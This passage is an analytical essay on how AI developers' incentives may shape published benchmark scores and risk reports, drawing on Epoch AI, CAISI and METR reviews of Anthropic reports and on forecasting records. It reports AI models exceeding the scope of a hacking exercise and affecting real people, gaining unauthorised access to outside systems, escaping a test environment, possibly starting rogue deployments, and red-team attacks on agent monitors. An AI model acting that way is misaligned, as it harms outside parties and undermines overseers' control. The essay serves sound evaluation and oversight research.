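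Hosting faults mostly lower scores. Epoch AI tested several open-weight models through different hosting companies and found that some hosts rejected requests when busy, returned empty answers or cut answers short. One ignored the setting that controls how long the model reasons. If a model would answer 80% of questions correctly, but 5% of its requests fail and the tester marks those as wrong, it will score 76%. The developer's honestly reported 80% will then look inflated by 4 points.

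Epoch AI removes nearly all such failures before it publishes a score, but other testers may be less careful. Hosts also had more trouble with a newly released model than with an established one, and outsiders are most eager to test new models quickly. If the gap between published and independent scores shrinks when outsiders repeat their tests a few months later, hosting faults probably caused part of it.

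Developers also have technical problems, which may raise their scores. OpenAI tested its models o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure issues. If a model solved 70% of those 477 and would have failed the other 23, its score on the full set would have been 66.8%.

A developer's stake may still influence its choice of scaffold. Epoch AI points out that a standard scaffold is better for comparing models, while the best available product is better for finding out what a model can do. Both aims are legitimate, and a developer that uses the best available product will get higher scores whether or not it cares about sales. A developer's score that is higher than an independent one may therefore mean only that the independent evaluator understated what the model can do.

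### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved just over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath. According to Fortune (2025), Epoch AI had said that earlier models solved less than 2%. In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the released version of o3, which scored about 10%. Crouse (2025) notes in *OpenAI's o3* that both the model and the benchmark had changed between the two tests. OpenAI may also have used more computing power, and it had an interest in announcing a high score.

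The set of problems had grown from 180 to 290, but this can't explain the whole fall in the score. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If the larger set contained all the original problems and the model still solved those 45, it would have scored at least 15.5% even if it failed every new problem.

The evidence for a change of version is much stronger. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation found the released model significantly weaker than the December preview on the Foundation's own reasoning benchmark. Since the same outside tester measured both versions, OpenAI's stake can't easily account for the difference. Candid.Technology quotes Wenda Zhou, an OpenAI employee, as saying the company changed the model to make it cheaper and more generally useful. An employee has a reason to give an innocent explanation,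 but the Foundation's result supports this one.

Computing power and tools probably contributed as well. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that o3-mini, a smaller model, scored 20% on FrontierMath with eight tries at each problem, and 32% when it could use Python. In Epoch AI's April tests, o3-mini ranked below a model that scored no more than 19%. Tools and other test conditions therefore seem to have changed o3-mini's score by at least 13 points, nearly as much as the 15 points in dispute for o3. We can't attribute all 13 points to the tools, because the two tests may also have used different sets of problems.

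The evidence about motive is mostly circumstantial. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to much of it. Critics could therefore suspect the company of training o3 on the problems. The Decoder reports that Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said he believed OpenAI's score was accurate, but that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it without testing the model on problems OpenAI had never seen. The later fall to 10% doesn't settle whether OpenAI trained o3 on the benchmark. A released model that had memorised the answers should have kept some of the advantage, unless retraining had removed it.

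OpenAI most likely reported a real result from a more powerful system than the one it later sold. If so, 25% was a fair estimate of what the company could achieve in December 2024 but overstated what its customers would get. OpenAI's stake may have influenced its decision to advertise the expensive preview, but the scores alone can't establish that.

### Choosing the version, the prompt and the final number

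A similar dispute arose over Meta's Llama 4 in 2025. Meta denied reports that it had published scores from an internal version instead of the one it released. Forlini reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that Meta had "fudged" the results. His admission is unusually direct evidence, although "fudged" doesn't specify what Meta did or how much it raised the scores. In Epoch AI's comparison, Llama 4 Maverick had the largest gap of the seven self-reported scores, but it was only 2.8 points, well within the range of chance. That comparison covered only one benchmark, so it could easily have missed a problem with the scores on others.

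Leaderboards based on users' votes, such as Chatbot Arena, are subject to the same selection effect as any other test if a developer can enter several unreleased variants and publish only the best one. An outsider who tests the released model on a different benchmark won't learn how many variants the developer left out.

The choice of prompt can also affect scores. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) tested six embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that computers can search and compare documents. They ran the models on 11 tasks, with about 40 reasonable prompts for each task. For most of the models, the published score was higher than the median score from those prompts. When one model used its best prompt on every task and its rivals kept their defaults, it rose from fifth place to third.

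We would expect this pattern if developers selected flattering prompts, but they could do that without intending to mislead. They may try a few prompts while building a model and report the one that worked best. Some published scores were also far below the median, because the default prompt suited the model badly. These models are small, and the results may not apply to the large language models that get most of the attention.

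A developer can also keep revising its scores until it publishes them, and sometimes afterwards. OpenAI changed several figures in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra on the day of the launch. Forlini compared archived copies of the page:

| Result | First version | Later that day | The next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
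| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

The first changes made Astra look better compared with Anthropic's model and OpenAI's own earlier one, but OpenAI reversed two of them fully and one partly. Other revisions raised the scores of Anthropic's models on a medical benchmark. OpenAI attributed the changes to corrections and ordinary variation between runs. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that such late changes are common.

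These revisions don't form a consistent enough pattern to prove bias. To test for it, an investigator would need OpenAI's record of which results its staff rechecked, including the ones they left unchanged. Public documents don't help much. For example, two Stanford researchers complained that OpenAI's system card didn't give the number of questions in the hallucination test.

### Choosing which benchmarks to publish

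Even if every published score is accurate, a developer can mislead readers by publishing only its best ones. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in announcements of 139 models during 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in the announcement of only one model.

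With so little overlap, readers often can't compare two new models on the same test. Baack and colleagues argue that developers use benchmarks more to tell a story of progress than to measure it. That may be right, but developers also have innocent reasons to vary their choices. A programming model needs different tests from one that interprets images, and old benchmarks become useless once every model does well on them. Baack and colleagues also left out the longer technical documents, where developers may report less flattering results.

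Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, used AI models to examine 40 technical reports on open-weight language models. In 22 of them, developers had copied at least some of their rivals' scores from other reports. Only eight reports gave results from rerunning the rivals under the same conditions as the new model, and eight included any evaluation by a third party. When scores are copied, readers can't tell whether a difference in scores comes from the models or the test conditions. Copying doesn't necessarily favour the new model, though, because the rivals' published scores may be inflated too.

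The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has made comparisons that help distinguish inflated scores from selective choice of benchmarks. In its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) first reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA Diamond. It then tested the model on nine benchmarks it had chosen before seeing any results. The model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported, but about eight months behind on CAISI's.

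| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (public) | 90% | 91% |
| PortBench (CAISI's private programming test) | 44% | 60% |

CAISI reproduced the GPQA result, which suggests that DeepSeek hadn't inflated that score. The six-month difference is more likely to come from the choice of benchmarks, although DeepSeek may not have chosen them to mislead. It may have concentrated on the skills that popular benchmarks measure. Its training data may also have contained some questions from those benchmarks, the problem that OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified. Nobody could have trained on PortBench unless its contents had leaked.

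CAISI may have its own stake in the results, since it belongs to the US Department of Commerce and was assessing a foreign competitor. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which announced CAISI's previous study, warned of risks to American national security. CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop the ones on which DeepSeek did well, though it could still have chosen benchmarks on which it expected Chinese models to struggle. However, CAISI also confirmed one of DeepSeek's best scores, which an evaluator determined to discredit the company would have had little reason to do.

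CAISI made the same comparison for a model from another Chinese company in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI reproduced Z.ai's scores on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics test. On CAISI's own mathematics benchmarks, the model scored 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommended, so an outsider who didn't know about the prompt would have understated the model's ability. Z.ai had described the model's programming ability as between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but it scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8.

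Z.ai published no results on cyber ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards against misuse. This omission may reflect a lack of testing more than a decision to hide bad results. CAISI did find a failure that Z.ai might have wanted to hide, which is that the model never refused to help develop software attacks. But CAISI also found that the model withstood every publicly known hijacking attack CAISI tried, a result that Z.ai could have advertised.

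### How rarely anyone can compare two scores

Most published results have no second score to compare them with. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiles about 102,000 results on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. That party was often an independent tester, so the figure doesn't mean that developers' claims make up nearly all the evidence. Developers were most often the only source for tests of agents, where the choice of scaffold matters most.

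Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups of results in which different organisations had reported the same measure. In 94 of them (51.9%), the scores differed by more than 5%. Some of these differences must be due to chance, because the 5% threshold is the same for small tests as for large ones. The 51.9% figure also doesn't show whether developers' scores were usually higher, so it can't confirm Donahue's average.

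Published records seldom contain enough detail to explain why a developer's score differs from an independent one. Reuel and colleagues looked for basic settings, such as the limit on answer length, in 180 cases where both a developer and an independent tester had reported a result. The developers' records contained none of these settings, while the independent testers' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

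The evidence so far suggests that developers' incentives affect which models, settings and benchmarks they advertise more than how accurately they report individual scores. For a stronger test, researchers could use data like Donahue's to check whether the gaps between developers' and independent scores are larger for flagship models than for minor ones, with the same scaffold, prompt and computing limits. They can't do this while developers leave those settings out of their published results.

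## Company risk reports compared with outside reviews

Outsiders can check a developer's benchmark score by running the benchmark again. They can't do this for a claim that a model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, because it is a judgement drawn from many tests, surveys and assumptions, so they usually review the developer's argument instead. Much of the public evidence comes from reviews of Anthropic's risk reports by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models.

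### Why the absence of a catastrophe settles little

Economists can score a budget forecast within a year or two, but the event a risk report assesses may never happen, whether the report was right or wrong. Suppose one reader thinks each new model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and another thinks the chance is 1 in 100. The chance of 20 models causing no catastrophe is 98% on the first view and 82% on the second. If none occurs, someone who gave the two views equal weight should favour the first by only 55% to 45%. It would take about 330 models without a catastrophe to favour it by 20 to 1.

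Precautions make scoring harder still. If a developer adds safeguards to a dangerous model and they work, nothing happens, just as with a harmless model. The ratings are also vague. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that "very low", "low" and "medium" risk have strict definitions. Without strict definitions, even a catastrophe wouldn't prove a "low" rating wrong.

Outsiders can score the smaller predictions that a risk claim rests on. A developer that thinks its model can't manage a month-long research project could name 20 such projects and say how likely the model is to complete each one by a given date. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) lists a shortage of predictions like these among its objections.

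### A survey of 16 employees

In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that focused on Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. In one section, Anthropic considered whether AI could automate research and development (R&D). Such automation might advance technology fast enough to upset the balance of power between countries, or help an AI system with dangerous goals achieve them. Anthropic rated the risk of such a catastrophe "very low" because it believed the model couldn't yet do the R&D work.

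Anthropic's automated tests could no longer rule out that the model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. In one internal set, the model had reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks. In another, it scored 0.613, and Anthropic needed a score below 0.6 to rule out equivalence. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey in which it asked 16 technical staff whether better scaffolding and tools could enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The threshold was a probability above 50%, and Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met it.

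METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, gives a less tidy count:

| Stage | Below 50% | Another answer, or no direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | 11 | 5 |
| After Anthropic went back to the five | 15 | 1 |
| Published result | 16 | 0 |

METR judged the evidence inadequate and said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests, and because customers had used the model for months without any credible report that the model had automated an important field. The lack of such reports is better evidence than the absence of a catastrophe, since many customers would have tried to automate their research and some would probably have announced a success. But that evidence didn't exist in February, so Anthropic may have given the right rating before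 it had good enough grounds.

### What could have caused each flaw

The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Employees who put the probability at 1% and at 45% would have ticked the same box, so even 16 sincere answers couldn't support a rating of "very low". Anyone using this questionnaire would have had the same problem, so the flaw is methodological in its effect. It probably arose because Anthropic's threshold was 50%. The scale was adequate for deciding whether staff thought the model would cross that threshold, but not for estimating a small risk.

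Incentives could still explain why nobody fixed the scale. METR recommended adding an option for probabilities below 1%, or letting staff write any percentage. Asking for numbers was evidently practical, because the same survey produced estimates of how much the model raised productivity, ranging from 30% to 700%. Drafts of the questionnaire would help show whether incentives caused the flaw. If someone proposed a finer scale and a manager rejected it because high answers might delay a release, the flaw was incentive-driven.

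The survey's wording is harder to classify. Its title mentioned ASL-4, a capability level at which Anthropic's policy calls for stricter precautions. According to the introduction, the survey would help in "ruling out or in" that level, which is fairly neutral. But the heading above the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this framing might lead staff to understate the model's ability, and classed it as a minor issue.

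Employees might follow such a hint to please their employer, or because hints influence everyone. To test this, Anthropic could give a neutral version of the survey to half its staff and to half of a group of outside researchers who had used the model, and give everyone else the original. If the heading lowered the outsiders' answers just as much, the effect could be explained without the employees' stake. The experiment would need far more than 16 people.

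Anthropic followed up only with the five employees whose answers implied a higher risk. It said the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. Some of the other 11 may have misread the question too, but nobody asked them. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

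Surprise could explain this as well as a motive could. The applicants in Ferman and Finamor's programming experiment were somewhat more likely to find a mistake when it produced an unexpected result, and the heading suggests that whoever wrote the survey expected low answers. The full messages would show whether anyone pressed the five to change their minds. Records of earlier surveys might show whether Anthropic had ever queried a surprisingly low answer. Better still, an outsider could re-interview all 16 without knowing their first answers.

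One of the five survey respondents did not answer the question directly. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the reply as a no. The published report also omitted the word "modest", which the survey had used to describe the improvements in scaffolding, so its claim was slightly stronger than the answers supported. Both slips favoured the company, but that would happen by chance a quarter of the time if each slip were equally likely to go either way. An investigator could check how Anthropic counted missing answers to questions in which it had no stake.

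The small sample mostly adds random error. If 10% of all technical staff believed that the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would include none of them 19% of the time. The choice of people may also have added bias. Anthropic deliberately included infrastructure staff and people from general research channels to make the sample more representative, and their estimates of productivity gains were lower than those in earlier surveys of heavy users. A representative sample is best for measuring typical use, but heavy users may know more about what a model can do at its best. It would help to know whether Anthropic chose the new sample before or after seeing what heavy users thought of this model. After its earlier experiments with programmers, METR was also sceptical that staff can judge AI's effect on their own work.

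Publishing the 0.613 score counts slightly in Anthropic's favour, because the score undercut its case. The 0.6 limit was only the test designer's judgement, so there were honest reasons not to treat it as decisive. An investigator would want to know whether Anthropic would have given the survey as much weight if the score had been 0.59.

METR also found a gap in the argument, largely unrelated to the survey. AI could greatly speed up AI research without fully automating it, for example by running and analysing all the experiments while people choose the direction. An assessor with no stake in the result would also miss this if they asked only about full automation.

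### Four reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). *Sabotage* here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. In November 2026, METR reviewed another Anthropic report's section on automated R&D in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

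| Review | Subject | Anthropic's rating | METR's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low but not negligible | Agreed, on the evidence Anthropic presented |
| March 2026 | Sabotage, Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Agreed, but would have been less confident without weeks of public use free of major incidents |
| May 2026 | Automated R&D, Opus 4.6 | Very low | Agreed, but only because of outside evidence |
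| November 2026 | Automated R&D, models of July 2026 | Low | Agreed, but thought the models might have crossed a warning threshold |

METR agreed with the overall rating every time, but over the first three reviews it relied more and more on evidence from outside the report. One likely reason is that models had improved until the usual tests stopped being informative, which would affect any assessor. Anthropic also came to have more at stake. Anthropic (2025) described its first report as a pilot, "not currently load-bearing" under its safety policy, whereas the staff survey was a main input in deciding whether stricter precautions applied. Because the models and the stakes changed together, the reviews can't show which change weakened the evidence.

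The four agreements are also weaker evidence than four independent opinions would be, because one organisation wrote all the reviews and relied heavily on information from Anthropic. Access also varied between reviews. For the November review, METR had a private version of the report and extensive internal data. About two weeks earlier, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

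A published report usually looks better than its first draft. An earlier version of the 2025 review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had revised its report in response. The draft written before outsiders commented is therefore better evidence of a developer's bias than the published report. METR made that draft easier to examine in 2026 by publishing reviews of both the original and revised reports.

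Some of the errors went against Anthropic's interest. In one test, the company measured how well Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic later told METR privately that the experiments had flaws and that the published result had probably overstated the model's ability, and so the danger. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered mistakes elsewhere. If a commercial stake had shaped every result, this mistake would probably have understated the danger.

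The November review contains the most useful disagreement, because it concerns something measurable. Anthropic's warning threshold was the point at which AI's own contribution doubled the pace of AI progress. The company said its research had become significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

Both statements could be honest readings of the same data. Suppose the best estimate is that AI has made progress 1.8 times as fast, with a standard error of 0.3. Then the pace has probably not doubled, but there is a 25% chance that it has. A reviewer who thinks a late warning does much more harm than an early one should raise the alarm at those odds. Anthropic had a reason to wait, since it planned to complete costly security and monitoring work by the time its models reached the threshold. A published estimate with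 a range, instead of a yes or no, would show how much of the disagreement came from the evidence and how much from each side's view of the harm a mistake would do.

### Biological risk and an accidental experiment

Tests for biological risk leave more room for judgement. A high score on the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined can show that a model can provide useful facts or help solve a laboratory problem, but not that a novice could use it to make a weapon.

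Developers can respond to this uncertainty by adding safeguards before anyone has proved the danger. In May 2025 Anthropic began to release models with classifiers, programs meant to block help with biological weapons. Such a precaution can be right even if the danger later proves small, because omitting a needed safeguard would do more harm than adding an unneeded one.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company later found the classifiers had not run, until April 2026, on the platforms through which contractors gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody noticed for 11 months. Anthropic then used one of its own models to search the conversations. The model flagged 62 as high risk, not counting those from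 Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read all 62 and found no clear misuse.

This accidental experiment provides little evidence about how dangerous the models were. If one person in 100,000 would seriously try to misuse a model in this way, a group of 50,000 has a 61% chance of including no such person. The discovery is more informative about the February risk report, which did not cover these platforms. In August, Anthropic raised its February rating of the risk from "very low" to "low".

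The February rating was wrong in the direction one would expect from a company with a commercial stake. But if nobody preparing the report knew of the fault, the cause was an incomplete checklist, and an independent assessor using the same checklist would have made the same mistake. Internal messages from before February could show whether anyone had raised the problem.

### Changing the threshold

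Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, says the company had also changed two of its thresholds. The threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, but now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, the company said its models might significantly help people trying to make these weapons but did not meet the new threshold.

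In the euro area, governments whose deficits were too high published optimistic forecasts because they couldn't individually change the 3% limit. An AI developer that writes its own policy can change its own limits. Anthropic's old wording was vague, and there may have been good reasons to replace it. Zvi expects developers to modify a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and thinks they should require much stronger reasons for doing so. Dated drafts would show whether Anthropic decided on the new wording before it knew the test results. A record of how often the company had tightened a threshold after a model stayed below it would also be informative.

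### A review by Anthropic's own model

Anthropic also had one of its models, Claude Mythos 5, review a section of the August report. The model could search internal messages, documents and code for anything the draft misrepresented, left out or redacted unnecessarily. The review, which took 24 minutes, begins by noting that a Claude model is assessing Anthropic's claims about Claude models. It calls the section candid and largely faithful to the record.

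The review also contains three criticisms, which Anthropic published and called fair. One part of the section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". A system for keeping certain material out of training data had failed repeatedly. Anthropic had also redacted an entire incident that the review ranked among the most informative about the model's behaviour. The review also says that senior staff had disagreed over whether to raise the rating for *misalignment*, the risk that models act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low".

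Mythos 5 had direct access to records that an outside reviewer would normally have to request. It lacks an employee's financial incentive, but Anthropic trained it and chose its instructions, and it may share blind spots with the models it was assessing. To test how far to trust such a review, Anthropic could run a positive control by removing several known incidents from a draft and counting how many of the omissions the model noticed. Running the same exercise with another developer's model would show whether Claude was unusually lenient towards Claude.

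### Other testers and other developers

Government testers can find problems that a developer has missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of a hacking exercise in 9 of AISI's 43 runs (21%), affecting real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off.

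Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes three cases of unauthorised access to outside systems in about 141,000 transcripts of the company's own tests, or one in 47,000. This rate is very different from AISI's, but the comparison can't show whether Anthropic's stake in the result affected its rate. The two figures cover different models and tasks, and AISI counted unsanctioned actions while Anthropic counted break-ins. In Anthropic's cases, the model had also been told that it had no internet access.

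In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that Anthropic had not fully answered whether the three incidents were the only ones. There was a fourth, which Anthropic's first search missed because it left out a set of transcripts. Staff found those transcripts while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no further cases as serious.

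The original omission favoured the company, but the much wider second search makes deliberate concealment less likely. Carelessness or a blind spot in Claude, which did much of the searching, could still explain it. All four incidents came from tests built by the same outside partner, whose systems had a faulty internet setting. The danger began with that shared fault, but Anthropic's stake could still have affected how hard it looked for the consequences. Zvi points out that Anthropic began looking only after events at OpenAI.

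METR's *Updates* describe a closer comparison between developers. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents. Later that year, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. The testers found new vulnerabilities at both companies. Similar weaknesses at two rivals suggest that monitoring methods are immature everywhere, although both companies would also gain from overrating their defences.

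METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* extended this approach to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small *rogue deployments*, running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop. METR acknowledged that it depended on good relations with the companies and had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor particularly relevant. Leaving out weak claims is sensible unless equally weak flattering ones stay in. A list of everything METR cut would show whether the omissions favoured the companies. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between the four companies, which readers would need to judge whether one developer's claims were less accurate than the others'.

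Rivals have a more obvious reason to be harsh. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly available models and published the results that August. Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 to be as well aligned as its own models or better in most respects, but had more concerns about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models were good at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted, but refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. Praise for a competitor goes against the tester's commercial interest, so it deserves more weight than criticism. But the companies may have been polite because each knew that the other was about to publish. They also chose their own tests, so the results would not reveal a weakness that both sets of tests missed.

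### When a developer holds back a model

A company is more convincing when it withholds a product than when it admits a fault, because it gives up more. The Next Web reports that Anthropic once withheld its most capable model, which had escaped a restricted test environment and emailed a researcher.

If a developer cancels a release because a model failed the company's own safety tests, readers can rule out the theory that any model would pass those tests, and can give more weight to the company's other approvals. But one cancellation can't show how many dangerous models pass the tests.

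A developer may also hold back a model to protect its reputation, especially soon after a public incident, when another failure could hurt it more than a delay would. The developer gives up less if it releases a similar model a few weeks later. Concern for reputation is still useful if it makes a company act on its tests, but it works only where outsiders are likely to discover a failure.

How companies treat models they use only internally could help separate concern for safety from concern for reputation. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed Model 2, a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that it did not plan to release. Anthropic reviewed the model before wide internal use and first tried it in better-controlled settings, but had not put it through the full set of tests it runs before a public release. There may be practical reasons for a shorter review, since the public can't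 misuse a model it can't reach. But for risks that arise inside the company, a developer concerned mainly with safety should be as strict with an internal model as with a public one.

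## Forecasts of AI progress by people with and without a stake

This section looks at forecasts that AI will pass a particular test by a particular date, because nobody can yet score a claim that AI is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. People with very different stakes have made such forecasts, and many of the dates have passed, so we can check whether each group tended to err in the direction that would benefit it.

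### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were either experts in subjects such as AI, climate change and pandemics, or *superforecasters*, most of whom had finished in the top 2% of an earlier contest to predict world events. Superforecasters had a reputation for accuracy to protect but no obvious stake in how fast AI advanced, whereas experts who work on the dangers of AI gain influence if it advances quickly.

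The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the 172 questions. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
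| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress. If the four results were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 based on the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 based on the experts'. Those odds overstate how badly the forecasts failed, because faster general progress in language models could have produced all four results.

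The experts' AI forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters', but the climate questions make it less clear why. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts expected more technical progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. They may simply have been more enthusiastic about technology, whether or not they had a stake in it.

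Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. Accuracy was also unrelated to the probability people gave to a global catastrophe, so we can't use these scores to judge whose long-term fears to trust.

Forecasters made the same kind of error in an earlier experiment, which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. By the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. The researchers' stake in AI had presumably not changed much between the two years, so learning from the first year's results is a more natural explanation for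 their improvement.

### Newer forecasts

The Institute now surveys a standing panel of 339 experts every month, including leading computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Some of the panelists' forecasts have already proved too cautious.

In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would reach 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant solving 5 of 15 problems, so luck may have played a part.

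In spring 2026, experts predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, and superforecasters predicted 3.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

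In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the panel's median expert also gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2027, and a 60% chance by 2040. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checking programs. The result adds to a series of forecasting errors in the same direction, though one such event doesn't refute a 10% forecast.

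A forecast also depends on the exact question. A small group on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a median date of December 2035 for AI solving a Millennium problem. The question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so Alpöge's work with Claude doesn't meet its terms.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey from the start of 2025 with a very different group of 421 respondents, mostly early in their careers. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Fast progress would vindicate them, so if that stake biased their forecasts, the forecasts should have been too high.

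| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

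On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the forecasts were too low by an average of 6.6 points. The respondents underestimated revenue by almost half, but expected about three times as much public concern as there was. They overestimated scores on only one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI later found many faulty problems in it, which may explain part of that error.

The largest benchmark error was on Cybench, a hacking test, partly because many respondents thought developers would avoid publishing high scores that could attract scrutiny. They lowered their forecasts to allow for this incentive, but its effect was either absent or smaller than they expected.

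### Company leaders, safety researchers and sceptics

Famous predictions are a poor sample of all predictions. If 200 people each made five yes-or-no forecasts by tossing a coin, about six would get all five right and about six would get all five wrong. Journalists could then describe the first group as insightful and the second as foolish, although both groups had used the same method.

A complete record avoids this problem. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, grades every forecast it has made. It counts 33 of its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. These totals don't show whether the wrong forecasts predicted too much or too little.

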